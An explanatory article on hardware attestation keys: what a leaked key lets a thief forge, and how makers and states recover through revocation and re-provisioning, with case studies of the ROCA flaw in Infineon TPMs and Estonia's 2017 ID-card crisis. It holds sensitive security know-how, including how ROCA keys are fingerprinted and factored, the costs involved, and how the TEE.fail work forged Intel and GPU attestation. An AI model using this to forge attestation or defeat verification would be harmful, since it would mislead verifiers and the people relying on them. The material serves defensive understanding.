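# Recovering from compromised hardware attestation keys: revocation, re-provisioning and their use in a treaty

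## What does a hardware attestation key prove, and what is lost when it leaks?

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip give a distant party signed evidence of what the chip is and which software it is running. The chip signs this evidence, called an attestation report, with an attestation key, a secret number that the maker intends never to leave the hardware. Cloud customers can ask for a report before they send private data to someone else's machine, and a bank can use one to turn away computers in an unknown state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes security features of this kind as one way for rival states to check each other's use of AI chips. In all these uses, the checking party relies on a key it cannot see, and if somebody copies that key, false reports pass the same checks as true ones. Recovery means making a valid report good evidence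 again.

### Signatures and certificates

A device that signs messages holds two matching numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. The device signs a message m by computing s = Sign(private key, m), and the checker computes Verify(public key, m, s), which returns yes or no. A yes means that whoever made s had the private key and applied it to exactly that message, since changing a single bit of m makes the check fail. Computing the private key from the public key is infeasible, provided the device chose its numbers well. The check cannot show who holds the private key or whether m is true.

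A certificate identifies the chip that holds the key. The chip's maker uses its own key to sign the chip's public key together with a description of the chip. Costan and Devadas explain in *Intel SGX Explained* that, by signing, the maker asserts that only the trusted hardware knows the attestation key and that the hardware uses it only for attestation. Everything a verifier later concludes about the chip depends on this assertion.

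In practice, there is a chain of several certificates. A wiki page of the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards) lists three levels for AMD's server processors. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for a whole product family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for one physical processor running one set of firmware versions. The key at the bottom signs the reports, although AMD calls it a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key.

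Intel's TDX, which shields a virtual machine from the software that hosts it, adds a step inside the machine. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of protected virtual machines in public clouds, one small protected program generates the attestation key on the machine. A second signs the new public key with a Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel's certificate authority has certified. This is an endorsement key, meaning a long-lived key that identifies one device and that the device's maker has certified. A thief could use it to certify further attestation keys, so it would be more useful to them than any single attestation key.

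### One attestation from start to finish

The prover is the party whose hardware makes the claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, so a signature that covers the nonce must have been made after the verifier sent it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's general architecture for remote attestation, points out that the signed measurements may be much older than the signature. For instance, they may be values that the chip saved when it last booted.

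Measuring software means computing a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip does this in layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel, and so on. No earlier code checks the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the maker's claim that it works correctly. A component that has to be trusted in this way is called a root of trust.

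In the scheme that Costan and Devadas describe, the chip then signs the hash of the software's initial state, the nonce, and a message that the running software supplies. The message makes attestation useful for more than a boot check, because a program could use it to include a summary of its own work, such as a log of a training run.

The verifier then checks the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the company's reference list for reports from its graphics processors, includes checks that the nonce in the report matches the one sent, the signature is valid, the certificate chain is valid and leads to NVIDIA, no certificate in the chain has expired or been revoked, and the measurements match reference values. NVIDIA publishes those reference values in signed files. Its *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that does the whole check for a customer and returns a signed verdict. Anyone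 who uses the service trusts NVIDIA for both the chip and the verdict.

Much of recovery depends on revocation, because a maker cannot undo its signature on a certificate, and the certificate may not expire for years. The sample AMD certificate on the IETF page, which a user fetched in April 2025, expires in April 2032. Makers therefore publish revocation lists, which are signed files of certificates that verifiers must reject even if they have not expired. AMD publishes one for each product line, and Intel publishes one for all revoked certificates of its Provisioning Certification Keys. NVIDIA's software queries an online service about each certificate in the chain and includes a nonce in the query, so that nobody can replay an answer from before the revocation.

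A revocation list protects only those who fetch the current version. After researchers built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its lists so that the bot's reports would fail. The sample verification tool that came with the bot still accepted the fake reports because it used a saved copy of the older list.

The last check is whether the machine's firmware is recent enough. Intel defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the hardware, firmware and software critical to the security of its protected environments. For attestation, that means everything that must be sound for a report to be true. Each TCB component has a security version number, which the maker can raise when an update fixes a flaw. The verifier compares the numbers for the prover's machine with the minimum it accepts. Certificates, revocation lists and minimum versions make up the verification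 collateral. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter this kind of material on the verifier's side defeats the attestation process. The attacker does not need to touch the chip to do this.

### What the thief gets

If every check passes, the verifier has learned directly that someone with the private key signed the report after the nonce went out. The verifier can conclude that the signer is a genuine chip, and that the chip measured its software honestly, only if the maker's assertion about the key is still true. A leak makes that assertion false, but the signature is still valid and the certificates still lead to the maker.

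A thief who has the attestation key can sign reports for software that never ran. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Foreshadow* with keys taken from Intel processors, convincing a remote party that a protected program was running while their code ran outside the protection. In *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a Provisioning Certification Key, which is one level above attestation keys in the chain. They used it to certify attestation keys they had made, and could then sign reports for protected machines that did not exist.

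The same team ran workloads without any protection on graphics processors (GPUs) while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They do not describe stealing an NVIDIA key. The forged Intel reports were enough, because the processor next to the GPU was supposed to confirm the connection between the two. An AI chip's report can therefore be worthless even when the chip's own key is safe.

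An attacker who fakes a machine still has to use a real chip's certificate. In Intel's current scheme, the forged reports can be traced to the processor whose key leaked, and a verifier with an inventory of declared chips could notice the same identity being used for two machines. Anonymous attestation prevents this tracing because a signature proves that it came from a group of genuine devices without showing which device signed. An attacker may therefore be able to use a single stolen key to impersonate many chips.

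If the maker has given each chip its own key, a thief who steals one cannot use it or its certificate to compute another chip's key. The same method of theft may work on other chips, but the thief has to repeat it for each one. The thief also does not get the maker's signing key, so they cannot certify a new chip identity, remove an entry from a revocation list or lower the minimum version that the maker publishes.

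### Four kinds of break

How much a software patch can repair depends on what leaked and how.

Some keys are weak from the start. Birkholz and colleagues tell implementers to attend to the quality of the random numbers behind a key, whether the factory or the device generates it. If the generator is faulty, as in the ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips, an attacker may be able to compute the private key from the public one without access to the device. A patch can correct the generator but not the keys it has already produced, so each affected device also needs a new key and a new certificate.

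An attacker can also extract a well-made key through a flaw in the processor or firmware around it, as in Foreshadow. A patch stops further theft, and is enough for a machine that was never attacked. But the verifier cannot tell which machines those are, and this type of attack need not leave traces in ordinary logs. A patch alone therefore doesn't restore the value of the reports. For that, the patched device needs a new key that the old firmware could never have exposed, and verifiers need a way to recognise it.

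A leak through physical access is harder to repair. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, and took the key from machines whose status in Intel's system was fully up to date. Intel indicated to them that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) can change the memory encryption they exploited, so a new key in the same chip could be stolen the same way. Losing the root seed, the secret fused into the chip from which its other keys derive, is worse, because anyone who has it can compute each replacement key that the chip derives from it and public values such as a version number. A patch cannot prevent that. The remaining options are to replace the chip or control who can get near it.

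A leak of the maker's own certifying key would do the widest damage. Fortanix, a company that sells software for protected computing, notes that anyone verifying an Intel report ultimately relies on one root certificate, as does anyone verifying the signed summary of which firmware versions are insecure. With the private key for that root, a thief could certify chips that don't exist and issue a false summary declaring vulnerable versions safe. Patching the chips would not help, because the fault would not be in the chips. Verifiers would have to replace the old root on their own systems, and the maker would have to certify every genuine chip again.

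Many attestation keys can leak from a factory even if the certifying key does not. Birkholz and colleagues observe that if the maker generates attestation keys outside the chips and copies them in, each key exists unencrypted somewhere along the way. A copy kept at the factory works as well as the one in the chip. Generating keys inside the chip avoids this problem, but the maker must then make sure that each public key it certifies came from the chip. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute their own public key and get a genuine certificate for it.

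### Revocation, re-provisioning and TCB recovery

Revoking a key or certificate means declaring that it must no longer be accepted. This stops the thief from using the stolen copy, but it also stops the honest owner's chip from attesting, even though the chip still works. Re-provisioning gives the device a new key and certificate so that it can attest again, but does not invalidate the stolen key. A device whose key has leaked therefore generally needs both revocation and re-provisioning.

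Trusted computing base (TCB) recovery applies to whole classes of machines. It patches the TCB and lets verifiers tell patched devices from unpatched ones. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes adding the latest signed components to the TCB, after which everyone concerned must deploy them. Intel starts the process by publishing a new TCB level, a new set of required version numbers for a given processor family. A machine falls behind if its owner has not updated it, so no individual key needs to appear on a revocation list.

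The three can happen together or separately. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* describes a combined process for the management firmware built into its platforms. An update with a higher security version number moves the device into a new group under Intel's anonymous attestation scheme, and software on the machine then fetches a new key automatically. By contrast, when Intel revoked the certificates behind the TEE.fail bot, it disabled that bot's reports but left the underlying weakness in every other machine of that type.

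Intel allows grace periods before unpatched machines count as out of date, because an immediate change could cut off a large share of a service's users. During a grace period, a verifier knowingly accepts machines with a published vulnerability. That is a reasonable trade-off for a commercial service whose users mostly want the protection to work.

### The treaty setting

Under a treaty, one state would operate AI chips and another would rely on the records those chips sign, such as records of how the first state trained a model or which model it used for inference (answering requests). Baker and colleagues list on-chip security features as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They want the layers to work against states determined to conceal violations, but expect the technical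 ones to remain open to circumvention until research advances. In commercial attestation, Intel and AMD rely on the data centre's owner to prevent physical attacks, and *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting the properties of large generative models, also excludes such attacks. Under a treaty, the owner is the party being inspected. It has the chips in its own buildings and a state's laboratories to work on them, and it would have good reason to hide that it had extracted a key, because it would want to use the key itself.

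## How did the ROCA flaw weaken TPM keys, and how were they replaced?

In October 2017, researchers announced that anyone could compute the private keys of many chips made by the German company Infineon from their public keys, without the access to the chip or its surrounding machine that stealing a key usually requires. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, whose title gave ROCA its name, Nemec, Sys and colleagues traced the flaw to a software library that Infineon had supplied since 2012 at the latest. They estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, login tokens and the security chips in many laptops.

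### The keys in a Trusted Platform Module

Those laptop chips are Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). A TPM is typically a small chip on the motherboard that stores keys and keeps a record of the software the computer has loaded. Each new entry in the record is a hash that also covers the previous entry, so software that starts later cannot erase an earlier one. To attest to what the computer has loaded, the TPM signs the current hashes.

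Three of a TPM's keys matter here. The maker installs the endorsement key at the factory, and the owner cannot change it. The attestation key, which TPM documents call an Attestation Identity Key, signs the reports. The TPM itself generates the storage root key when somebody takes ownership of the chip. Because the chip has room for very few keys, it encrypts the rest under the storage root key and keeps them outside.

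Anyone who computes the private attestation key can forge reports directly. An attacker with the storage root key can decrypt the stored attestation key and use it to forge reports. An attacker with the endorsement key could vouch for attestation keys of their own, as Chuang and colleagues did with a stolen Intel key.

The attacker may well be the computer's owner. In a mailing-list post, *Millions of high-security crypto keys crippled by newly discovered flaw*, Gilmore (2017) welcomed the flaw because owners could factor their own TPM's public key and then attest to whatever a copy-protection system required. A state that wanted to mislead treaty inspectors could forge reports in the same way. The inspectors could forge them too, since they need the public key to check reports, and the inspected state could then claim that a genuine report was forged.

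### How Infineon built its primes

An RSA key is made from two large secret primes, p and q. The device publishes their product N, and anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute the private key. If the primes are random and have 1,024 bits each, nobody knows a feasible way to factor N.

The ordinary way to find a prime is to pick a random number, test it, and try again if it isn't prime. This is slow on a small chip. Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024), in *TPMScan*, a study of 78 TPM firmware versions, report that a separate TPM chip needs seconds on average to generate an RSA key and sometimes minutes. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* describes an accelerated algorithm, Fast Prime, for cases where time is short. Nemec and colleagues never saw its code, but they worked out from the keys it produced that every prime had the form

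p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The number M is the product of the first several dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and it is the same for every key of a given length. Only k and a are secret. Since 65537 shares no factor with M, its powers don't either, so no candidate built this way is divisible by any of the small primes in M. The chip therefore wastes less time testing numbers that were never going to be prime.

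M takes up most of each prime. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime has 1,024 bits and M has 971, which leaves 53 bits for k. The choice of a adds about 256 bits, because the powers of 65537 start to repeat after roughly 2^256 steps. Each prime therefore has about 309 bits of randomness instead of close to 1,024. The keys were weak because the attacker also knew the form of the primes. The reduced randomness alone would have left the keys safe in practice, because there were still far too many possibilities to try one by one.

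A similar method, published by Joye and Paillier in 2006, avoids the problem. It multiplies a fresh random number that shares no factor with M by powers of a constant, so it can produce every remainder a large prime could have. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) guessed that Infineon had oversimplified this kind of design by leaving out the random starting number. The flaw's discoverers confirmed to them that the library used only powers of a single constant.

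### Recognising a weak key

If the primes p and q equal 65537^a and 65537^b modulo M, their product N equals 65537^(a+b) modulo M, which is also a power of 65537. Anyone with the public key can therefore test whether it is affected by checking whether N is a power of 65537 modulo M.

As a small example, suppose M is 11 × 37 = 407. The powers of 65537 then leave only six different remainders when divided by 407 (1, 10, 100, 186, 232 and 285), while a random large prime could leave any of 360. Taking k = 1 and a = 3 gives p = 407 + 186 = 593, and taking k = 3 and a = 1 gives q = 1,221 + 10 = 1,231. Both are prime, and the public number is N = 593 × 1,231 = 729,983. Somebody who sees only N can divide it by 407, get the remainder 232, and find that number among the six.

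Another test checks the small primes one at a time, as the discoverers' published tool did. Bernstein and Lange found from the tool's source code that an affected key always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. The toy key leaves 1 when divided by 11 and 10 when divided by 37. An ordinary key such as 601 × 1,237 = 743,437 leaves 2 when divided by 11, so the first division shows that it is unaffected.

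About one ordinary key in 60 would pass both of these checks by chance. Nemec and colleagues used 39 small primes, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 2^-154. They found no false alarms in a million keys from OpenSSL, a widely used software library, and no misses in three million keys from Infineon's library. Each check takes microseconds. This speed helps owners find their weak keys, but it helps attackers just as much, because they can scan a large collection and use their computing time only on keys they know they can break.

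### From the public key to the private key

Trial division is enough to factor 729,983 in the toy example. The smaller factor cannot exceed 854, and only 14 numbers up to 854 have the right form. One of them, 593, divides 729,983.

For real keys, the attacker guesses a, which gives a guess r for the remainder of p, and then has to find k. Coppersmith's method does this without trying every k. The expression f(x) = M·x + r equals p when x = k, so it is divisible by p there, as is N. The method combines f and N into a new expression g that is also divisible by p at x = k, but has such small coefficients that g(k) is closer to zero than p is. The only multiple of p that close to zero is zero itself, so g(k) = 0, an ordinary equation that a computer can solve quickly. (The real calculation uses a power of p, but the reasoning is the same.) If the guess for a was wrong, the method finds no factor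 and the attacker tries the next value.

With the full M, this would take about 2^255 guesses at worst. But M has 971 bits, and Coppersmith's method only needs it to have a quarter as many bits as N, or 512 for a 2,048-bit key. The attacker can therefore drop some of the small primes from M. Both p and q still have the same form when the smaller product replaces M, and there are fewer powers of 65537 to guess. In the toy example, dropping 37 leaves M = 11 and cuts the six possible remainders to two. Nemec and colleagues searched for the best set of primes to keep and found one with a product of about 552 bits. It requires about 21 billion guesses, each taking about a fifth of a second.

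Longer keys are not always safer against this attack. For example, a 1,280-bit key is harder to break than a 2,048-bit one. A 3,072-bit key uses the same M as a 2,048-bit key, so the attacker knows a smaller share of each prime, and the estimated time to break it rises to more than 10^25 years. Some device owners could therefore protect themselves by choosing an unusual key length, although the discoverers advised this only as a last resort. Owners of TPMs built to the older 1.2 specification could not do this because those TPMs support only 2,048-bit RSA keys.

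### What breaking a key cost

CERT-EU's *UPDATE RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017), an advisory from the EU institutions' computer security team, gives the time and cost of factoring a vulnerable key on 1,000 rented Amazon machines. A 1,024-bit key would take at most 45 minutes and $76, and a 2,048-bit key at most 17 days and $40,300. On average, both time and cost would be half as much.

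The figure for 2,048-bit keys is an extrapolation. Nemec and colleagues broke randomly chosen 1,024-bit keys, but for 2,048-bit keys they generated 137,000 on an affected card and broke the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, each in less than a week. There is little reason to doubt the estimate, because every guess takes about the same time. If anything, it is too high for a well-equipped attacker, because anyone who already owned the computers and wanted to break many keys would pay about $944 per key for electricity.

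The attack also got faster almost at once. The discoverers held back their method until a conference in early November, but Bernstein and Lange used the announcement and the detection tool to rebuild it within a week, and their version ran 5 to 25 per cent faster on 2,048-bit keys. On 7 November, CERT-EU updated its advisory to say that improvements could make the attack more than ten times faster in some cases, and that specialised hardware could speed it up further.

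Bernstein and Lange's best guess was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier. They offer no direct evidence, but a 2016 paper had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. A TPM's owner could not have told by examining the TPM whether its key had been broken, because the attacker does all the work on other computers.

### Replacing the keys

Infineon, which had known of the flaw since February 2017, wrote a new key-generation function and released TPM firmware for both new chips and chips already in use. Nemec and colleagues had expected that organisations would have to replace whole laptops, because they wrongly thought TPMs kept the key-generation code in read-only memory. Many smartcards did keep it there, and Estonia had to find another way to repair its identity cards.

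The firmware update fixed how TPMs generated new keys but left existing keys weak. In *Update Your Security Processor (TPM) Firmware*, Microsoft therefore told Windows users to install the Windows updates, then update the firmware, then clear the TPM. Clearing came last because a TPM cleared before the firmware update would generate another weak key.

Clearing a TPM removes the keys and secrets stored on it, so everything that relied on the old keys had to be set up again, which for some owners was more trouble than any attack they were likely to face. For Windows Hello for Business, a sign-in system that uses TPM keys, Microsoft's *Windows Hello for Business mitigation plan for vulnerability in TPM* has the user disconnect the computer from the company's directory, update and clear the TPM, and rejoin. Users of virtual smart cards had to delete and re-enrol them, and anyone with an encrypted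 disk had to suspend its protection before clearing the TPM. On Chromebooks, the firmware update required a reset that discarded everything in the TPM, including disk encryption keys, according to Google's documentation as quoted in inks' *Chromebook TPM firmware vulnerability* (2017).

An attacker who had copied a computer's encrypted keys before the owner cleared the TPM could still decrypt the copies with the old storage root key. Owners therefore also had to replace every key that the old root key had ever protected, and verifiers had to stop accepting the old attestation keys.

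The detection test let a verifier identify weak keys from the public key alone, without trusting what the device reported about its firmware. After most thefts, by contrast, the verifier has to work out which keys to reject from firmware versions and dates. The difficulty with ROCA was deciding what to do with the machines that failed the test. Gilmore predicted that companies could not refuse every TPM-generated key because they would have to deny service to all their customers. He overstated this, since other makers' TPMs were not affected, but a service with many Infineon users would have had to let them re-enrol before rejecting their old keys.

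### Why the endorsement keys survived

Re-enrolment works only if the verifier can recognise the chip. If Infineon had used Fast Prime for endorsement keys as well, recovery would have been much harder, because the owner cannot replace an endorsement key and its certificate covers only that key. Newer TPMs can derive the key from a secret seed unique to the device, as strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0* describes, but that would not have avoided the problem, because a corrected algorithm would derive a different key from the same seed and Infineon would have had to certify it.

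Infineon states that the flaw did not affect endorsement keys, because the company generated them during production with a slower algorithm. Its account does not mention replacing these keys or their certificates, which would have been unnecessary if the statement is right.

Svenda and colleagues later found independent support for this. They had endorsement keys from only two TPMs with the faulty firmware, but neither key had the ROCA fingerprint. Every key that Fast Prime produces has the fingerprint, so these two must have been produced another way. The comparison covered TPM 2.0 chips, so for the older TPM 1.2 chips the main evidence is still Infineon's own statement.

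Infineon seems to have been lucky that the endorsement keys were generated outside the chip, because this kept the most important key away from the faulty code. Makers do this to save time, since a whole batch of TPMs would otherwise have to wait for the slowest one to find its primes. It carries the risk of copying that Birkholz and colleagues warned of. After the flaw was found, an owner could generate a new attestation key on updated firmware and still use the endorsement key to show which chip it came from.

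A patch could not fully fix a later flaw either. Svenda and colleagues found that in some TPMs that Intel builds into its processors' firmware, one part of a secret number used in each signature never changed. An attacker who has nine signatures from such a TPM can compute the private key that made them. Intel's later firmware does not have the fault, but an attacker can still compute an old key from nine signatures it made before the update.

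### What certification had missed

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the faulty library. Nemec and colleagues also found it in devices certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. Infineon says it used Fast Prime only after thorough reviews, and that no mathematical weakness emerged during certification.

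It isn't clear how closely the evaluators examined the library's method for choosing primes. Bernstein and Lange ask whether BSI never requested a justification for the algorithm, or received a faulty one and failed to notice. They report that the journalist Hanno Böck apparently asked BSI questions and got no answer. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the discoverers' disclosure page, explains that the flaw does not depend on a faulty random number generator, so testing the generator would not have helped. The key would be weak even if the numbers k and a were perfectly random.

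A very simple test of the finished keys would have caught the flaw. If evaluators had divided 20 public keys from the library by 11, they would have seen only the remainders 1 and 10. With sound keys, the chance of that is about one in a hundred trillion. The discoverers found the flaw without the source code, by studying the statistics of keys they had exported from cards. But evaluators would have had to think of checking for such a pattern, and Common Criteria gave Infineon a reason to keep the algorithm from other people who might have thought of it. Nemec and colleagues point out that a product earns extra points if its implementation is hard for attackers to obtain. Fast Prime seems never to have been reviewed publicly.

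The certificates were not much help in the recovery either. Infineon's first repaired TPM 2.0 firmware was certified within six months of the private warning, which Svenda and colleagues consider notably fast. But they searched the public certification documents of selected TPMs and found no mention of changes made in response to known vulnerabilities, so a buyer could not have learned which chip had the flaw by comparing certificates.

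### How many were never updated?

There seems to be no public count of TPMs that still have the faulty firmware. Computer makers distributed the update separately for their own models, and owners had to install it and then clear the TPM themselves. Weak chips also came from old stock. In its October 2017 customer note, *Introduction of TPM firmware security update regarding RSA key generation*, Infineon scheduled some repaired versions for as late as February 2018 and kept the older firmware available but did not recommend it. In April 2019, 18 months after the public announcement, the firmware company 3mdeb (2019) tested two TPM modules of one model and found that they still generated weak keys.

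A verifier with a list of machines could count the affected ones itself, but testing only the keys already in use could mislead it. A chip that has been updated may still hold a weak key from before the update, and a vulnerable chip may hold a sound key that was generated elsewhere. CRoCS therefore recommends having the device generate a new key and testing that one as well as the existing keys.

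## How did Estonia replace the keys on its identity cards in 2017?

Estonia could not correct the faulty key generator in its identity cards, so it switched them to another generator already on the chips. By the end of March 2018, 494,000 cards had new keys, and most of their holders had installed them from their own computers. The state then revoked the old certificates on the cards that had not been updated. These keys identify people and do not attest to software, but like a chip maker whose attestation keys have become unsafe, the state had to get new keys into devices that other people held and stop everyone from accepting the old ones.

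An Estonian card holds two private keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents, and its signatures have the same legal force as handwritten ones. Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card, according to *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a review by the country's Information System Authority (RIA). For most of these services, a handwritten signature or a face-to-face check was no longer an acceptable substitute.

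### From the warning to the final revocation

On the evening of 30 August 2017, a researcher from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic told RIA about the flaw. RIA's annual security report, *Küberturvalisus 2018* (2018), explains that an attacker without the card could in theory have logged in as the cardholder, signed documents in their name and decrypted files meant for them.

The authorities told the public about the vulnerability on 5 September. *Potential security risk could affect 750,000 Estonian ID cards*, from the public broadcaster's ERR News, reported that the government was recommending mobile-ID, which uses a phone's SIM card instead of an ID card. RIA later put the number of affected cards at nearly 800,000. The number probably rose in part because the police, who issue the cards, kept handing out vulnerable ones until 24 October.

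An attacker needs a cardholder's public key, and Estonia published cardholders' certificates, which contain these keys, in an online directory. The security writer Schneier, in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, quotes RIA's head, Taimar Peterkop, as saying that the authorities had restricted access to the directory. This would have slowed an attacker who had no certificates yet, but it did not affect copies that people had already made. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, based his research on certificates from this directory, so outsiders did collect them.

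On 16 October, the researchers who found the flaw published a summary of their findings but withheld the method. According to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, the police saw no reason in the summary to suspend or revoke any certificates and still planned to start updates in November. RIA had sent test cards to service providers so they could check their systems.

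The update came slightly earlier than planned. RIA released the software on 25 October, and on 31 October the police let all holders update their cards. Two days later, the cabinet agreed to suspend every weak certificate at midnight on 3 November. Holders could still renew their certificates until 31 March 2018, and the state revoked the remaining weak ones on 1 April.

Services that check certificates reject a card whether its certificate is suspended or revoked, so suspension was enough to block the use of any stolen keys. It also let holders renew their certificates on the same card, whereas revocation would have required a new card. Cybernetica, an Estonian security company that helped design the solution, points out in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that suspension worked only where services checked certificates properly.

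### New keys from other code

Cybernetica estimated that issuing new cards would take at least a year, because the state would have had to choose a chip, program and test it, get it certified and buy the cards before the police could hand out the first one. The state also could not generate secure keys on a server and copy them to the existing cards, because a card's signatures were legally binding only if its keys were generated on the card and never left it.

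Cybernetica considered keeping RSA with an unusual key length, which the flaw's discoverers suggested as a last resort, but the chip could not generate 3,072-bit keys. It could generate keys for elliptic-curve cryptography, which does the same jobs as RSA with different mathematics. An elliptic-curve private key is a random whole number d. The chip computes the public key as Q = d·G, where G is a fixed public point on the curve and d·G means d copies of G added together under a special rule for adding points. Nobody knows a feasible way to get d back from Q on a well-chosen curve. Generating these keys doesn't require secret primes, so the chip never runs the faulty Fast Prime code.

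Cybernetica chose P-384, a US government standard, from the elliptic curves that the chip supported, mainly because operating systems and applications could already use it. Most signing software was also ready because Mobile-ID had moved to elliptic curves some years before. But the card's drivers and many services' websites needed changes, and engineers had to build a new way to encrypt and decrypt files.

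To update a card at home, the holder put it in a reader and ran the new software. The card received a new program and generated new key pairs, and the holder got new certificates for the public keys. Before the card was issued, its maker had loaded it with separate secret keys for managing it. The maker can use these keys to install programs, have the card generate keys and write certificates to it after issue. The management keys are symmetric, meaning that the maker and the card hold the same secret, and they do not depend on RSA. An attacker who had computed a holder's RSA key should therefore not have been able to take over the update with that key alone.

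### Queues and priorities

The remote update system already existed. Course notes from the University of Tartu describe two earlier rounds of updates, the second of which replaced certificates that relied on SHA-1, a hash function that had become insecure. However, the system could not handle so many cards at once, which Cybernetica considered the main weak point of the operation. Technical problems began on the first day of general updating, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

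Only about 40,000 users had updated their cards by the evening of 2 November, according to AFP's *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017), so the suspension would cut off about 95 per cent of the affected cards. To keep essential services running, the government reserved updates from 3 to 5 November for about 35,000 people who needed the card at work. A government statement on id.ee (2017), the state's website for card users, lists doctors, justice officials and registry-office staff among them. The health minister still expected some disruption in hospitals over the following weeks.

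The police then extended their opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres at weekends. By 8 December, 327,000 users had new certificates, about two-fifths of those affected. By the deadline at the end of March, 494,000 had them, including 354,000 who had updated remotely. Most of the other 140,000 had to visit a service point, and the queues would probably have been much longer without the remote option.

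The final total is about 62 per cent of the affected cards, but RIA says it is 94 per cent of those used electronically. This implies that about 30,000 cards in electronic use missed the deadline. Most of the other holders used their cards only as physical identity documents, which did not require an update.

Those holders had been as exposed as everyone else while their certificates were valid, because an attacker could forge a signature without the card or its PIN, even if the holder had never logged in with the card. Suspending all the weak certificates protected these people without requiring them to do anything, whereas an update campaign alone would have missed them.

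### The decision to wait

Estonia left the weak keys valid for just over nine weeks after the warning. RIA knew from the start that it would have to suspend them, but wanted a replacement ready first. Suspending them immediately would have interrupted electronic health services, tax filing, bill payments and the exchange of documents between government offices. Only slightly over 100,000 people had mobile-ID at the time, and many services did not accept it.

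The risk of waiting depended mainly on how much an attack would cost. RIA estimated the cost at up to $80,000, about twice CERT-EU's figure for a single key, perhaps because each card has two keys. An attacker would have had to pay this again for each victim, so stealing from ordinary people would rarely have been worth the money, but forging the signature of a wealthy businessperson or a senior official could have been.

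Estonians could also vote online with the card (Parsovs, 2021, *Estonian electronic identity card and its security challenges*). RIA reports that a record number did so in the October 2017 local elections, while the keys were still weak. At the prices CERT-EU gives, computing one key for each of 1,000 voters would have cost about $20 million on average, so large-scale fraud by this method seems unlikely. But a state could have afforded to compute enough keys to change a close result in a small town.

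RIA also expected the danger to grow once the attack became public. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 of the experts involved, describes a race to remove the risk before the researchers published on 30 October. But Bernstein and Lange used what was public in mid-October to rebuild the attack within a week, so a capable attacker could have had a working method for well over a week before the suspension.

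When the cabinet acted, Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said that the threat had become real, although the authorities knew of no identity theft. The government said the flaw had drawn the attention of international criminal networks because it had turned out to affect cards and computers around the world.

Critics objected more to what officials said during the delay than to the delay itself. Schneier guessed in September that the problem was worse than politicians were admitting. The *Estonian eID article* (2017) by EDRi, a European digital rights organisation, sets out how the official position changed. RIA said on 5 September that the risk was not enough to cancel the cards, and on 16 October that the card was still safe. By 30 October it was recommending an update, and three days later it announced that it would block every affected card. Other critics argued that postponing revocation and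 letting people renew suspended certificates remotely broke the legal requirements for electronic identity.

EDRi also rejected the defence that nobody had been harmed. It argued that nobody could be sure of this, and that if it was true, Estonia had been lucky. The first point is sound, because a login with a computed key looks the same to the service as one with the real card. EDRi conceded that Estonia had arguably handled the matter better than some other countries.

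The delay seems justified. Before 25 October the state had no replacement to offer, so it would have had to shut down much of the country's administration for at least seven weeks to prevent an expensive attack on one person at a time. Some cards had also had weak keys for almost three years, so waiting added little to the risk from anyone who had found the flaw earlier. The official reassurances are harder to defend, because people with a lot to lose could have moved to mobile-ID in September, and the reassurances gave them little reason to hurry.

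### The dispute with the card maker

The police later sued Gemalto, which made the cards. They sought about €1.5 million in compensation for the 2017 flaw, according to ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise*. They separately claimed €152 million, accusing the company of generating keys outside the chips for years in breach of its contract, according to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* put the number of cards involved at more than 74,000.

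Parsovs had helped to uncover this by finding that Gemalto had sometimes copied the same private key into the cards of different people, who could then impersonate each other. Cards that share a private key also share a public key, so anyone with enough certificates can find them. The certificate directory that the authorities restricted to hinder attackers was therefore also useful for finding the manufacturer's mistakes.

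Estonia had to repair this fault separately. In 2018 it invalidated the certificates of about 12,500 cards still in use that did not meet the security requirements. Their holders could not update these cards and had to apply for new ones or use mobile-ID, according to id.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*.

Gemalto had hoped to settle out of court. In October 2018, it announced its own claim against the police for breaking off the negotiations (Gemalto, 2018). The two sides settled in February 2021, with Gemalto agreeing to pay €2.2 million.

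### What made recovery possible

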